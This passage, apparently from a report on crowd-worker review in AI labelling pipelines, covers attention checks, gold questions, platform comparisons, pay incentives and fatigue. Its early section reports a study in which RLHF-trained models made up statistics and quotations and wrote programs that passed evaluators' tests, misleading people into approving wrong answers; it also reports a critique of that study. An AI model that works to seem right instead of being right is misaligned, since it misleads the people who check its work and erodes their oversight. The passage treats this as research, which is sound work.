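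Some of the workers were rushing, but many also lacked a standard of comparison. When workers saw a human story beside the GPT-2 story, they rated the human story 3.49 and the GPT-2 story 2.70 on average, much closer to the teachers' ratings. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a consistent scale, while most crowd workers rated only one or two. A builder can fix part of this problem by showing workers reference answers and giving them practice items. Three ratings each for 200 stories cost $187.50 from the teachers, about 30% more than the $144 paid to the crowd.

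Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested more capable evaluators on harder material in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common method of training chatbots to give answers that people rate highly. A second model, the reward model, usually rates the answers in place of people. To test whether this training makes a model more correct or only more convincing, the researchers had people judge its output before and after RLHF.

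For questions about long passages, the researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. All were native English speakers with experience of this kind of reading, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They saw the passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to choose an answer. They earned $3 for a correct answer and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programming, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Each group judged output for 250 questions from both versions of the model without knowing which version had produced it.

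The researchers trained the passage model in two ways, using a reward model based either on ratings of similar arguments or on general chatbot preferences. The table shows how often evaluators were wrong overall and how often they approved a wrong answer.

| Task | All errors, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
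| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. On the passages in the first row, people were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. If five people with that accuracy had voted and their mistakes had been unrelated, the majority would have been right only about 34% of the time.

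Lower effort doesn't explain these results. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages with both versions of the model. On programming, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model had become better at inventing statistics and quotations that supported a wrong answer, and its faulty programs often passed every test the evaluator thought of.

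Lack of time probably explains some of the errors. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, the speed He and colleagues used to set their workers' pay. The evaluators had time to search a passage for a relevant paragraph but not to read it through. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had supplied the correct answers, so people could answer these questions when they had long enough.

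The training half of the study has drawn serious criticism. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the passages so short that the model lacked the information to answer about 86–88% of the questions. The reward model never saw the passages, and with both limits the model had little to learn except how to sound right. When the critics reran the version with general chatbot preferences, using the full text and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues replied that many companies also have to shorten texts during training, and that human raters with limited time can't check long documents either.

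The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it affects the findings about the evaluators much less. The critics did not retest the evaluators, who had the passage in front of them and still approved up to 70% of the wrong answers, regardless of how the model had come to write them. In the programming task, the code also cut off some of the problem descriptions, but the critics doubted that this accounted for most of the effect. The figures may not apply to a fallback layer, because the evaluators always saw the model's argument before answering. Workers who see only the question might do better.

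Polished mistakes are a particular problem for escalation because the judge can miss them too, as the cheap judge JEV sometimes did. If the case then goes to a worker who is drawn to the same answer for the same reason, the worker will confirm the judge's error.

### Hard questions and open questions

Some cases are hard because workers lack the knowledge or time to decide them. A program either has a bug or doesn't, even if nobody in the crowd can find it. Other cases are hard because informed people disagree, for example about whether a joke is offensive. A vote on the joke shows only which opinion was more common among the people who happened to be working, and can't uncover a right answer.

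A small panel's majority vote doesn't show very reliably what most workers think. Suppose 60% of all workers would call a joke offensive. A panel of five will label it offensive about 68% of the time, and two separate panels will disagree about 43% of the time. The pipeline still records each result as a settled human decision.

Many of the "errors" in studies of crowds are partly disagreements of this kind. He and colleagues examined 200 fragments that their best crowd method labeled differently from the biomedical expert. They judged that 65 could reasonably take either of two labels and that another 27 depended on the surrounding text. For GPT-4's differences from the expert, the numbers were 82 and 53. This suggests that people were better than GPT-4 at using context, and that neither could have reached 100% by being more careful. The doctoral student, who knew the labels well, matched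 the expert only 85.9% of the time.

Letting reviewers talk to each other is one way to find out whether they disagree because one of them doesn't know something or would still disagree if they knew the same facts. Karpinska and colleagues had two of their teachers reconsider 60 ratings on which they had disagreed strongly. In about 20% of cases, a teacher now disagreed with their own earlier rating, which they put down to a simple lapse. In others, one teacher lacked a piece of general knowledge that the other could supply. After discussion they agreed on 80% of the stories, and their remaining disagreements came from how strict each of them was. Adding more reviewers won't settle disagreements that remain when both people know the same facts.

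If a worker lacks knowledge, the remedy is a reference text, more time or a more expert colleague. If the question is open, someone has to decide what the rule is, which is why the content-moderation router described earlier had a separate answer for unclear policies. If nobody can make the rule clearer, the builder can at least record that the vote was three to two, so that a model trained on the label doesn't treat it as certain.

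### From crowds to a few experts

Most of the evidence on crowds dates from 2023 or earlier. Models have improved greatly since then and human workers have not, so a crowd that narrowly lost to GPT-4 would probably lose to a current AI judge by more on the same task. Subjective work may be an exception. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which models matched or beat crowds at detecting opinions and emotions but did worse on hate speech and sarcasm, where they relied on surface cues and missed the context. However, those studies are from 2023 and 2024, so they also describe older models.

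Newer research has moved away from comparing crowds with models. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assume that models will do most of the labelling and ask how to use a few hours of an expert's time. The lead author also led the 2024 study of GPT-4 and crowds, but this study used no crowd workers. Six models from different companies, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted 6,595 remarks by tutors into 30 categories of teaching strategy, following an early draft of two experts' instructions. The experts labelled a separate set of 4,032 remarks, which served as the test set.

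Disagreement between the models was a good guide to difficulty. Their combined labels scored 0.66 (where 1 is perfect) on the ten categories where the models disagreed least and 0.30 on the ten where they disagreed most. The two experts then each spent a little under three hours labelling 60 disputed remarks and explaining their reasons. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used their explanations to rewrite the instructions. With the new instructions, the score on the most disputed categories rose to 0.57. Accuracy across all remarks rose from 53.4% to 64.9%, compared with 57.8% for instructions that the experts had refined by hand over six months.

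The experts' role mattered. When GPT-5.6 Sol proposed changes to the instructions and the experts only checked them, accuracy stayed between 52.0% and 53.7%, about where it had started. Each expert spent less than an hour checking, so the comparison isn't quite fair. The experts had also made the answer key, so some of the improvement may come from models learning how these two people judge remarks. An accuracy of 64.9% is still low for labels that someone intends to rely on, although the scoring counted only the first label for the 6.1% of remarks where the experts accepted more than one.

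Here, 120 human answers changed how the models labelled thousands of items, whereas in a conventional fallback layer each answer settles only one. This makes much better use of a specialist paid by the hour, but it requires someone who knows the answer and can explain it. A majority vote from five crowd workers comes with no explanation unless the builder asks for one.

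## Attention checks and questions with known answers

He, Huang and colleagues found in their 2024 comparison of GPT-4 with a crowd that removing bad workers can matter more than the formula for combining answers. Builders can find these workers in several ways, from a test before the first task to a comparison of everyone's answers at the end. Most of these methods catch people who aren't trying. A fallback layer also needs to catch people who try hard and still get escalated cases wrong, and the usual methods are much worse at finding them.

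### Approval ratings and entry tests

*GooAQ* (2021), a dataset of questions and answers collected from Google, used Mechanical Turk workers to check its quality. It admitted only workers with at least 5,000 completed tasks and a 99% approval rating, which is the share of a worker's past submissions that customers accepted. Those workers then had to answer about six test questions without a mistake.

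An approval rating identifies workers whose work customers have refused, but customers seldom refuse any. Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* that academic researchers are expected to pay everyone who finishes, so an account that submits rubbish can keep a good record. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) required an approval rating above 98% on both Mechanical Turk and Prolific, a platform built for academic research. In their standard five-minute survey, run in the summer of 2025, they suspected 8% of the Prolific workers and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk workers of using AI.

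An entry test is better evidence because the worker has to do something. But it covers only a few questions on one occasion, and most workers in the 2024 crowd study passed one and then did little better than guessing. A builder may learn even less from asking people about their qualifications. In Hartmann (2026), *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, workers who listed "English language" as an area of expertise labelled pronouns with 68.5% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for workers who didn't list it. Hartmann suspects that Prolific's category was too vague to pick out linguists.

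### What attention checks catch

Some attention checks give an instruction, such as "select strongly agree". Others describe something that can't have happened to the worker, such as having had a fatal heart attack while watching television. A right answer shows only that the worker probably read that one question.

Pass rates depend heavily on how difficult the check is. In *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) gave the same survey to people from five sources. On Mechanical Turk, 98.4% could multiply 3 by 4 and 93.8% selected "strongly agree" when told to, but only 75.8% remembered a colour mentioned in the consent form, and 52.2% could later say which 75-second video they had watched. On Prolific, 98.6% remembered the colour and 83.5% could identify the video. A builder who used only the multiplication question would have seen almost no difference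 between the two crowds.

Attention checks can also fail people who are paying attention. Douglas and colleagues cite research in which some people took "All my friends are aliens" seriously, reasoning that everyone is an alien if there is life elsewhere. In another study they cite, about 15% of respondents gave incoherent answers, and roughly 2% of the whole sample gave such answers but still passed the instructed checks. AI tools can also pass typical checks, as a later section explains.

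### How the platforms compare

For the largest comparison in *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2021) recruited about 500 people from each of five sources in September 2020, without any quality filters. Each person faced two attention checks and had to summarise two sets of instructions in their own words. Two of the sources, Qualtrics and Dynata, are panel services that find respondents for the customer. Another, CloudResearch, recruits from Mechanical Turk but offers its own filters.

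Douglas and colleagues turned on CloudResearch's filters and used a broader test. To count as high-quality, a respondent had to pass at least four of five attention checks, take three minutes or more, have a unique location, and not admit to answering carelessly, among other conditions.

| Source | Passed both attention checks (Peer) | Understood both instructions (Peer) | High-quality (Douglas) | Cost per high-quality respondent (Douglas) |
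|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 68.7% | 81% | 67.9% | $1.90 |
| CloudResearch | 46.6% (no filters) | 45% (no filters) | 62.0% (filters on) | $2.00 |
| Mechanical Turk | 45.5% | 42% | 26.4% | $4.36 |
| Qualtrics | 22.5% | 52% | 53.2% | $8.17 |
| Dynata | 22.1% | 51% | not tested | not tested |

Prolific ranks first in every column, but the order of the other platforms depends on the test. Mechanical Turk workers passed the attention checks about twice as often as Qualtrics respondents, yet fewer of them understood the instructions. This may be because experienced workers learn to recognise attention checks, as Peer and colleagues suggest. The "high-quality" score is also odd, because people who admit to being distracted fail it, while distracted people who don't admit it pass.

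Three of the five authors of the Peer paper worked for Prolific. *Reply to MTurk, Prolific or panels?* (2021) challenged an early version of the paper and pointed out those ties, and CloudResearch's team objected that the test was run without its filters. Peer and colleagues then ran a second study that used filters on every platform. Prolific scored 5.87 out of 7 for overall quality, CloudResearch 5.78 and Mechanical Turk 4.55. (*Erratum to Peer et al. (2021) Data quality of platforms and panels* later corrected some of the honesty results without changing the conclusions.) Mechanical Turk and CloudResearch drew on the same pool of workers and required the same approval rating, so the difference between them probably came from CloudResearch's own blocklist. Douglas and colleagues, who had no ties to any platform, also put Prolific and CloudResearch well ahead.

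More recent comparisons give a similar ranking. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, Prolific workers passed an average of 2.79 of three checks, compared with 2.36 on Qualtrics and 2.28 on Mechanical Turk. But careful vetting can close the gap. In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025), video ratings by vetted Mechanical Turk workers had a correlation of 0.94 across clips with ratings by screened Prolific workers.

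A platform's quality can also change quickly. Cohen and colleagues report that Prolific's pool became skewed in July 2021 after a blogger recommended it to an audience of mostly young women as a way to make money. A good result from 2021 may therefore no longer hold, particularly now that Mechanical Turk has closed.

### Gold questions and their arithmetic

A gold question looks like any other item in the queue, so workers can't save their effort for it as easily as they can for an obvious check. Liu, Cai and colleagues tested this in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) with 90 Prolific workers who compared chatbot answers. Some of the test items were ordinary comparisons with a clear answer, and others told the worker which option to select. Workers who got all the test items right were more accurate on the remaining work than workers who missed any,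 and the difference was larger when the test items were ordinary comparisons.

A few gold questions can still misjudge a worker through luck. Suppose a customer uses five questions with two possible answers each. A worker who is right with probability $p$ gets all five right with probability $p^5$. If the customer allows one miss, the chance of passing is

$$p^5 + 5p^4(1-p).$$

| Pass mark | Guesser (50%) | 70% accurate | 90% accurate |
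|---|---|---|---|
| 5 out of 5 | 3% | 17% | 59% |
| At least 4 out of 5 | 19% | 53% | 92% |
| At least 16 out of 20 | 0.6% | 24% | 96% |

The strict rule keeps out nearly all the guessers but also rejects 41% of the workers who are 90% accurate. The lenient rule keeps most of them but lets in about a fifth of the guessers. If half the applicants guess and half are 90% accurate, guessers make up 5% of those who pass under the strict rule and 17% under the lenient one. Using 20 questions improves both results.

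*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. Someone who labels 400 items would get 20. The customer needs a supply of new gold questions, because workers notice repeated ones and warn each other about them.

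Extra questions help less once workers know that a bonus depends on the result. Liu and colleagues model a worker who puts in just enough effort to pass. With a handful of questions, that worker needs a comfortable margin against bad luck. With hundreds, the score reflects effort more precisely, so the worker can ease off until they are barely above the pass mark, where luck still decides many results. If effort were fixed, the uncertainty about who passes would shrink exponentially with the number of questions $n$. With workers who adjust their effort, it shrinks only in proportion to

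$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}}.$$

Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.4. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens of questions and a hundred.

Gold questions can also train workers. Hettiachchi and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers draw boxes around every face in a photograph, and accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. Of the five remedies the researchers tried, including bonuses and splitting up the task, only *visible gold* improved quality. It tells workers how they did on a test item right after they answer it. The best version raised box accuracy by 7.5% over the baseline. But the feedback reveals which items were tests, and the choice of examples can bias how workers treat the rest.

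### Completion times and agreement

Completion times identify people who can't have read the material. Douglas and colleagues set their limit at three minutes because a research assistant needed that long to complete the survey while reading every question. About 17% of Mechanical Turk workers and 10% of Prolific workers finished faster.

Completion time is much less informative about everyone else. The median worker took 619 seconds on Mechanical Turk and 625 on Prolific, although the two crowds differed greatly in quality. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for other workers. Xu and Malkin had expected the suspected AI users to finish sooner, but the difference could be due to chance. For an escalated case, a builder can estimate the shortest plausible reading time. At 250 words a minute, a 600-word document takes nearly two and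 a half minutes, so a 40-second answer is worth checking, although the worker may have gone straight to the sentence that decides the case.

Comparing workers' answers with each other needs no answer key and identifies anyone who answers at random. But it also gives a low score to a careful worker when the others make the same mistake.

Another option is to check whether workers' answers are consistent. Douglas and colleagues asked one opinion question twice, 21 questions apart. The two answers had a correlation of 0.87 on Prolific and 0.54 on Mechanical Turk. This check works even on questions without a right answer, but a lazy worker can pass a badly designed version. Peer and colleagues measured consistency within a questionnaire in which some statements were worded the opposite way round. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the group of Mechanical Turk workers who had passed the attention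 checks scored 0.94, and the group who had failed scored −0.12. On a second questionnaire, with no reversed statements, the inattentive workers looked about as consistent as the attentive ones, probably because they could get a high score by ticking the same column all the way down. In a review queue, the builder can show the same two chatbot answers again later with their positions swapped.

### The price of discarding workers

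Hartmann's pronoun study, from November 2026, is an example of how much screening can cost. In it, 73 people each labelled 48 Reddit comments, deciding whether "they" meant a group, an unspecified person or one particular person. The task took about an hour, and the Prolific workers earned £15 an hour, which is high for the platform. Four comments in each set were unclear unless the worker opened the linked discussion, so they served as attention checks that looked like ordinary items.

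Hartmann wanted a group comparable to good student assistants, and started with 41 crowd workers who claimed expertise in English and seven local students. Hartmann first removed anyone who scored below chance on the context-dependent comments, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. That left 18 crowd workers and two students. Since Hartmann had also paid the other 23 crowd workers, the cost per 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33, in line with the ratio of 41 to 18. The students were cheaper, at $68.75.

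Only about eight of the original 48 people seem to have failed the context-dependent comments, since the 20 who remained are half of 40. The second step removes half of whoever is left, even if the crowd is excellent, so the removal of 23 of the 41 workers doesn't show that all 23 were inattentive. The discarded answers were still useful. A majority vote that included all 48 people was right on 86.2% of the comments, while the 20 selected people averaged 78.5% individually. The best AI model, Kimi K3, reached 94.5%. With nobody discarded, the crowd cost $59.82 per 100 *correct* answers and the students cost $85.13.

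Some of the workers' mistakes came from the instructions. Workers were supposed to label "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many labelled them as generic, apparently because another rule classed statements about all members of a group as generic. Hartmann later revised the categories. A gold question based on one of those comments would have penalised people for applying the instructions sensibly. When many otherwise accurate workers miss the same gold question, the builder should check the answer key before blaming them.

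### Does exclusion bias the crowd?

Researchers disagree about how readily to exclude people who fail a check, because exclusion changes who is in the sample as well as how careful the answers are on average.

Keeping careless workers also biases the results. Random answers to a yes-or-no question pull the result towards 50%. Douglas and colleagues cite studies in which low-quality respondents strengthened or reversed a correlation. Peer and colleagues found that a high approval rating wasn't enough to keep such people out, and concluded that researchers may still need to exclude those who fail attention checks.

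A single failed check, however, is weak evidence that a person is generally inattentive. *Online panels in social science research* reports that 45% of people who failed an opening screener but continued anyway passed all four later attention checks, compared with 78% of those who had passed the screener. A strict screener would therefore have excluded many people who went on to pass every later check. Strict checks may also exclude some groups more than others. In Peer and colleagues' first study, people on phones gave lower-quality answers than people on computers, so these checks could remove more phone users.

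The best evidence on this comes from *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* (Stagnaro and colleagues, 2026), which compared samples from nine sources, totaling 13,053 people. Two very simple checks at the start considerably improved the quality of answers without making the samples less representative. This supports light initial screening, but doesn't show what happens when a builder adds several stricter filters.

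Attention checks can make a crowd less representative, and whether that matters in a fallback layer depends on the kind of case. An unrepresentative crowd can still judge whether a program has a bug, as long as its members can find bugs, but the crowd's make-up affects the label when the question is whether a joke is offensive. Suppose half the workers use phones and half use computers, and 40% of phone users and 60% of computer users find the joke offensive. The whole crowd is evenly split, but if a check removes half the phone users, 53% of the remaining workers will call the joke offensive.

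### Testing workers on hard cases

Gold questions have a more basic problem in a fallback layer, which follows from how people choose them. Liu and colleagues argue that a gold question needs a nearly certain answer. Otherwise the customer can't distinguish a careless worker from a thoughtful one who disagrees. They propose scoring each pair of chatbot answers with a reward model and keeping the pairs with the highest certainty,

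$$c = \left|P(\text{first answer preferred}) - \tfrac12\right|.$$

An escalation rule does the opposite and sends people the items the model is least certain about. A builder who used both methods with the same model would test workers on items that the pipeline never escalates to them.

The earlier example of workers who are right on 95% of ordinary items and 45% of misleading ones shows how much this matters. Suppose a specialist is just as accurate on ordinary items but is right on 85% of misleading ones. One of these workers and the specialist each take a test of five gold questions, with one miss allowed.

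| Gold questions | Ordinary worker passes | Specialist passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items | 98% | 98% |
| Misleading items | 13% | 84% |

The easy test doesn't separate the specialist from the other worker, even though the specialist is nearly twice as accurate on the cases that mislead people. Easy questions with known answers also don't detect workers who copy from an AI. If an AI answers every test question correctly and with high confidence, a worker who pastes the questions into a similar AI will get a perfect score.

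Gold questions should come from past escalated cases, and experts should settle the answers, with at least two answering each case separately. The set should include cases that the automated judge got wrong, so that workers who copy its answer fail. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) warns that preparing enough varied gold questions takes considerable time, and says they work best for objective tasks with strict rules.

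The two experts in the 2026 study of tutoring remarks each needed about three minutes per disputed item, including their explanations. At that speed, two experts would spend a combined ten hours on 100 cases. At $150 an hour, the low end of the rates that Bianet reported, that costs $1,500, or about $21 per usable gold question if they agree on 70 of the cases. At the $400 an hour that recruiters have advertised for attorneys, each usable question costs about $57. The builder also has to replace questions as workers start to recognise them.

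Using fewer questions with known answers is cheaper, but *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) notes that a small number can give an inaccurate picture of a worker. Someone who gets 16 out of 20 hard questions right scores 80%, but their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. With the same score on 100 questions, the range narrows to 71–87%. Few workers on a short project will answer that many, so a builder may learn more by pooling the results to estimate the whole crowd's accuracy on hard cases.

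Even expert-labelled gold doesn't cover the whole queue, because the test leaves out the 30 cases on which the experts disagreed, and workers will keep receiving others like them. When the experts agree on a case that the judge got wrong, the builder can also use it as a seeded error to test the whole layer as well as the individual worker.

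## Pay, workload and fatigue

Hard cases take time to judge, even for capable workers, and the usual ways of paying crowds mean that workers lose earnings by taking that time. Long hours can wear down even people who want to do well, and people who seldom see mistakes become more likely to miss the next one.

### What a minute of thought costs

Open crowds usually pay a *piece rate*, a fixed price per item. At 12.5 cents per item, a worker who takes 30 seconds on each finishes 120 an hour and earns $15, while a worker who takes 3 minutes finishes 20 and earns $2.50. The price would have to be 75 cents for the slower worker to earn $15 an hour.

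An automated judge can cut workers' hourly pay even if the price per item stays the same. Suppose each item pays 12.5 cents, and nine items in ten take 30 seconds while the tenth takes 3 minutes. Workers who label all ten earn $10 an hour. If the judge handles the nine quick items and sends the crowd only the slow ones, workers earn $2.50 an hour. A builder therefore needs to time the escalated items separately before setting a price.

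Extra thought pays off for the worker only if it makes payment likelier. If thinking takes extra time $\Delta t$, the worker could earn $w$ an hour elsewhere, and the thought raises the chance of a payment $r$ by $\Delta p$, it is worth the trouble when

$$\Delta p \cdot r > w \cdot \Delta t.$$

At $15 an hour, spending 3 minutes instead of 30 seconds costs a worker 62.5 cents in time. If the extra thought raises the chance of payment by 20 percentage points, the payment has to exceed $3.12 to make it worthwhile, so the customer would have to add a bonus of about $3 to the 12.5-cent price. Paying 75 cents for the full 3 minutes is much cheaper. The formula leaves out pride in the work and the value of a good record, and many workers are more careful than it predicts.

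The threat of rejection can also make answers less reliable. A Mechanical Turk customer could reject an answer, and the worker then lost both the payment and some of their approval rating. A customer without an answer key may judge workers by whether they agree with each other. A worker who has tested a program might be 90% sure it has a bug but think there is a 70% chance that most other workers will miss it. By that estimate, the worker has a 30% chance of being paid for reporting the bug and a 70% chance of being paid for approving the program. This gives the worker a reason to submit the answer they expect from the majority even when they think it is wrong, and a chatbot can supply such an answer in seconds.

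Paying workers for agreement works on some tasks. In the Mechanical Turk experiment in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers. This makes sense when most people get the answer right, because workers can then predict the others' answers by working out the correct one. But when a question misleads most people, the same scheme pays workers to repeat the mistake.

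### When more money improves the work

In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk and found that higher pay led workers to do more tasks but not to do them better. Better-paid workers also thought the work was worth more, so the extra money didn't motivate them. The form of payment mattered more than the amount. Paying workers for meeting a quota produced better work at lower cost than an equivalent piece rate. The Pennsylvania Gazette reported that Watts used the results to question whether raises improve performance.

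Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, got a different result. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article containing 20 planted typos, for a base payment of 50 cents. Some workers could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. These workers found 1.3 more typos on average than workers who were offered no bonus. Workers who got the extra $1 unconditionally also found 1.3 more, but cost $1.50 each, compared with 97 cents for the group that had to earn it.

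The researchers then tried a $1 bonus on three other tasks.

| Task | Effect of the bonus | Did workers who took longer do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding typos | 1.3 more typos found | Yes, by 0.42 typos per minute |
| Spotting differences between pictures | Better than every other payment scheme tested | Yes, by 0.17 picture pairs per minute |
| Copying out handwriting | No significant effect | No |
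| Transcribing accented speech | No significant effect | No |

Ho and colleagues concluded that bonuses help when a task is *effort-responsive*, meaning that people can do it better by trying harder. Proofreading is an example, because a second pass through an article turns up more typos. Bonuses didn't improve handwriting transcription, but workers already copied 95.2% of the handwriting correctly, which left little to improve. The speech recordings are stronger evidence, because accuracy there was only 75.4% and a bonus still made no difference. Trying harder for a dollar apparently didn't help workers make out words through a heavy accent.

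The size of the bonus also matters. In the proofreading task, a 5-cent bonus had almost no effect, while each extra dollar was associated with about 1.4 more typos found. This helps explain some earlier failures, such as an experiment that offered a 3-cent bonus on top of 30 cents. The share of typos workers were asked to find mattered less. Targets of 25% and 75% gave similar gains, though the evidence for the 25% target was weaker. A target of 100% gave no clear gain, perhaps because some workers gave up.

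Ho and colleagues suggest that higher unconditional pay helped here, though it hadn't in 2009, because of what workers thought they had to do to get paid. Mason and Watts gave extra instructions, which may have made the required standard clear. The proofreaders had to guess how many typos would be enough, and they had more reason to play safe when more money was at stake. When Ho and colleagues promised payment to anyone who found a single typo, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer typos.

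Fear of rejection makes people work harder, at least where effort makes acceptance more likely. In a fallback layer, it also pushes them towards the expected answer. Ho and colleagues found that, among workers who could earn the bonus, guaranteeing the base payment made no significant difference to quality. A builder could therefore guarantee the base payment and pay a bonus for correct answers on expert-labelled hard cases, so that workers never lose money for an unusual but correct judgment.

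Later work suggests that clearer instructions may improve accuracy more than higher pay does. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports an experiment in which 307 people labelled images for £4.50, and some were offered a further £3 for accuracy. The bonus raised accuracy by 3%. Replacing loosely worded standards with clear rules raised it by 14%, and workers with both reached 86.7%, the highest of any group. Pay can also be too high. In *Crowd IQ* (2012), Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers a standard IQ questionnaire and found that performance suffered when pay was too high as well as when it was too low.

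Effort helps more with some escalated cases than others. A worker can find a contradictory clause in a long contract by reading carefully, but effort won't help a worker who knows no pharmacology answer a question about a rare drug interaction if they aren't allowed to look it up. Time limits can also stop effort from helping. The evaluators in the RLHF study had only three minutes per passage, so double pay for right answers could do little to help them.

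Ho and colleagues recommend running a small pilot at fixed pay and plotting time spent against quality. On an escalation queue, this plot can be misleading because confused workers also take a long time, which can hide the benefit of effort. Conscientious workers may also be slower but do better work for reasons other than the extra time. Giving randomly chosen workers extra paid time would show more directly whether time improves quality.

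### Time limits and unclear grading

Labelling firms often pay by the hour, which should remove the penalty for taking time to think, but many bring it back by timing the work. The most detailed recent account of American workers is AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, based on a survey of 160 people and 15 interviews between April and July 2025. AWU-CWA is a union that organises workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and TechEquity campaigns on labour conditions in technology. They recruited through social media and workers' networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, and a few of the percentages don't add up, so the survey is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

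The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Waiting for tasks took at least three hours a week for 66% of workers and more than eight for 26%, but only 30% were paid for that time. At that wage, someone with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid hours earns an average of $11.76 an hour.

About 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of these thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. One Telus worker who checked YouTube videos for rule violations said the job paid for five minutes per video, however long the check took, even if the video lasted three hours. A former Outlier worker described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text.

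An average task time is a bad time limit for escalated cases, even if the firm calculates it honestly. If the average covers the whole workload, nearly every case in the fallback queue will need longer. More than 60% of respondents skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because the time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Workers who skip a case for this reason are being honest, but the case then waits for someone else. The workers most willing to accept a three-hour video with a five-minute limit may be those who don't intend to watch it.

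Workers also often didn't know what counted as good work. Only 14% said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, and 36% called them very unclear. About 31% had been suspended, usually without pay. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said that a reviewer without it had marked them down, and that managers suggested doing more tasks to raise their average instead of appealing. Under those conditions, a worker who suspects the obvious answer is wrong has good reason to keep quiet.

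The report also describes a policy change at Google in late 2024. Raters could previously skip specialised AI answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but the new policy encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. This removes one of the most useful things a worker in a fallback layer can do, which is to admit that a case needs someone else. Customers can make it safe for workers to give that answer by paying for it in full, as long as they check that workers don't use it to avoid every difficult item.

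### Quality over months

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) found that quality hardly changed over months of the same work among crowd workers who completed at least 100 tasks. The study looked for a decline from boredom or carelessness in about nine million Mechanical Turk annotations, collected over three to nine months. Workers described parts of photographs, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other workers' questions and answers.

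| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers (agreement with the majority) | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Workers got about 25% faster at checking, from 4.5 seconds per item to less than 3.4. About 7% of the people describing images ended up reusing phrases that were correct but would suit almost any picture.

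In a follow-up experiment with 1,134 workers, the researchers varied the accuracy required to avoid rejection. Requiring 96% on the test items instead of 70% had no significant effect on accuracy, which averaged 93–95% in every group, but it did affect who stayed. Where workers could see their score and the 96% threshold, 200 of 267 stopped working once their score fell below it.

These results are reassuring about boredom, but the items were easy and the workers had plenty of time. For one item, workers judged whether "the zebras have stripes" was a true description of part of a photograph. Other workers' votes determined which answers were correct, so a mistake that the whole crowd gradually adopted would not have shown up. The workers whose performance stayed stable had also chosen to continue, and people who got tired of the task could leave.

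The same behaviour could cause trouble in a queue of difficult cases. Workers who settle on a strategy within their first few tasks may choose one that suits ordinary items and keep using it on misleading ones. Speeding up by 25% does little harm on simple questions about zebras, but it may cause workers to miss a subtle error in a long answer. A strict pass mark may also drive out honest workers, whose true accuracy on hard items might be 75%, while those who have found a way to match the answer key stay.

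Hata and colleagues also found that a worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their later accuracy to within 3.4 percentage points on average. They suggest that customers can check good workers less often. A builder should be slower to reduce checks on escalated cases, because each task in the study contained many small judgments, and because the mix of cases will change whenever someone updates the judge.

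### Tiredness within a day

A worker's accuracy can drop every afternoon even if it is the same overall in June as in March. Hata and colleagues' method could easily miss this daily decline because they tracked each worker over their whole history on the task, and any stretch of that history includes both fresh and tired hours.

Hata and colleagues' review of earlier research gives reasons to expect a decline. A US Air Force study found that airmen's mental performance kept deteriorating during long compulsory shifts. Crowd workers can usually stop when they like, which may be why the crowd data look so much better. But other research in the review found that people misjudge how much rest they need, return to work before they have recovered, and then perform worse. Workers who need the money are also less free to stop. The Telus worker in Virginia who told the union about earning $14 an hour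 was working eight hours a day.

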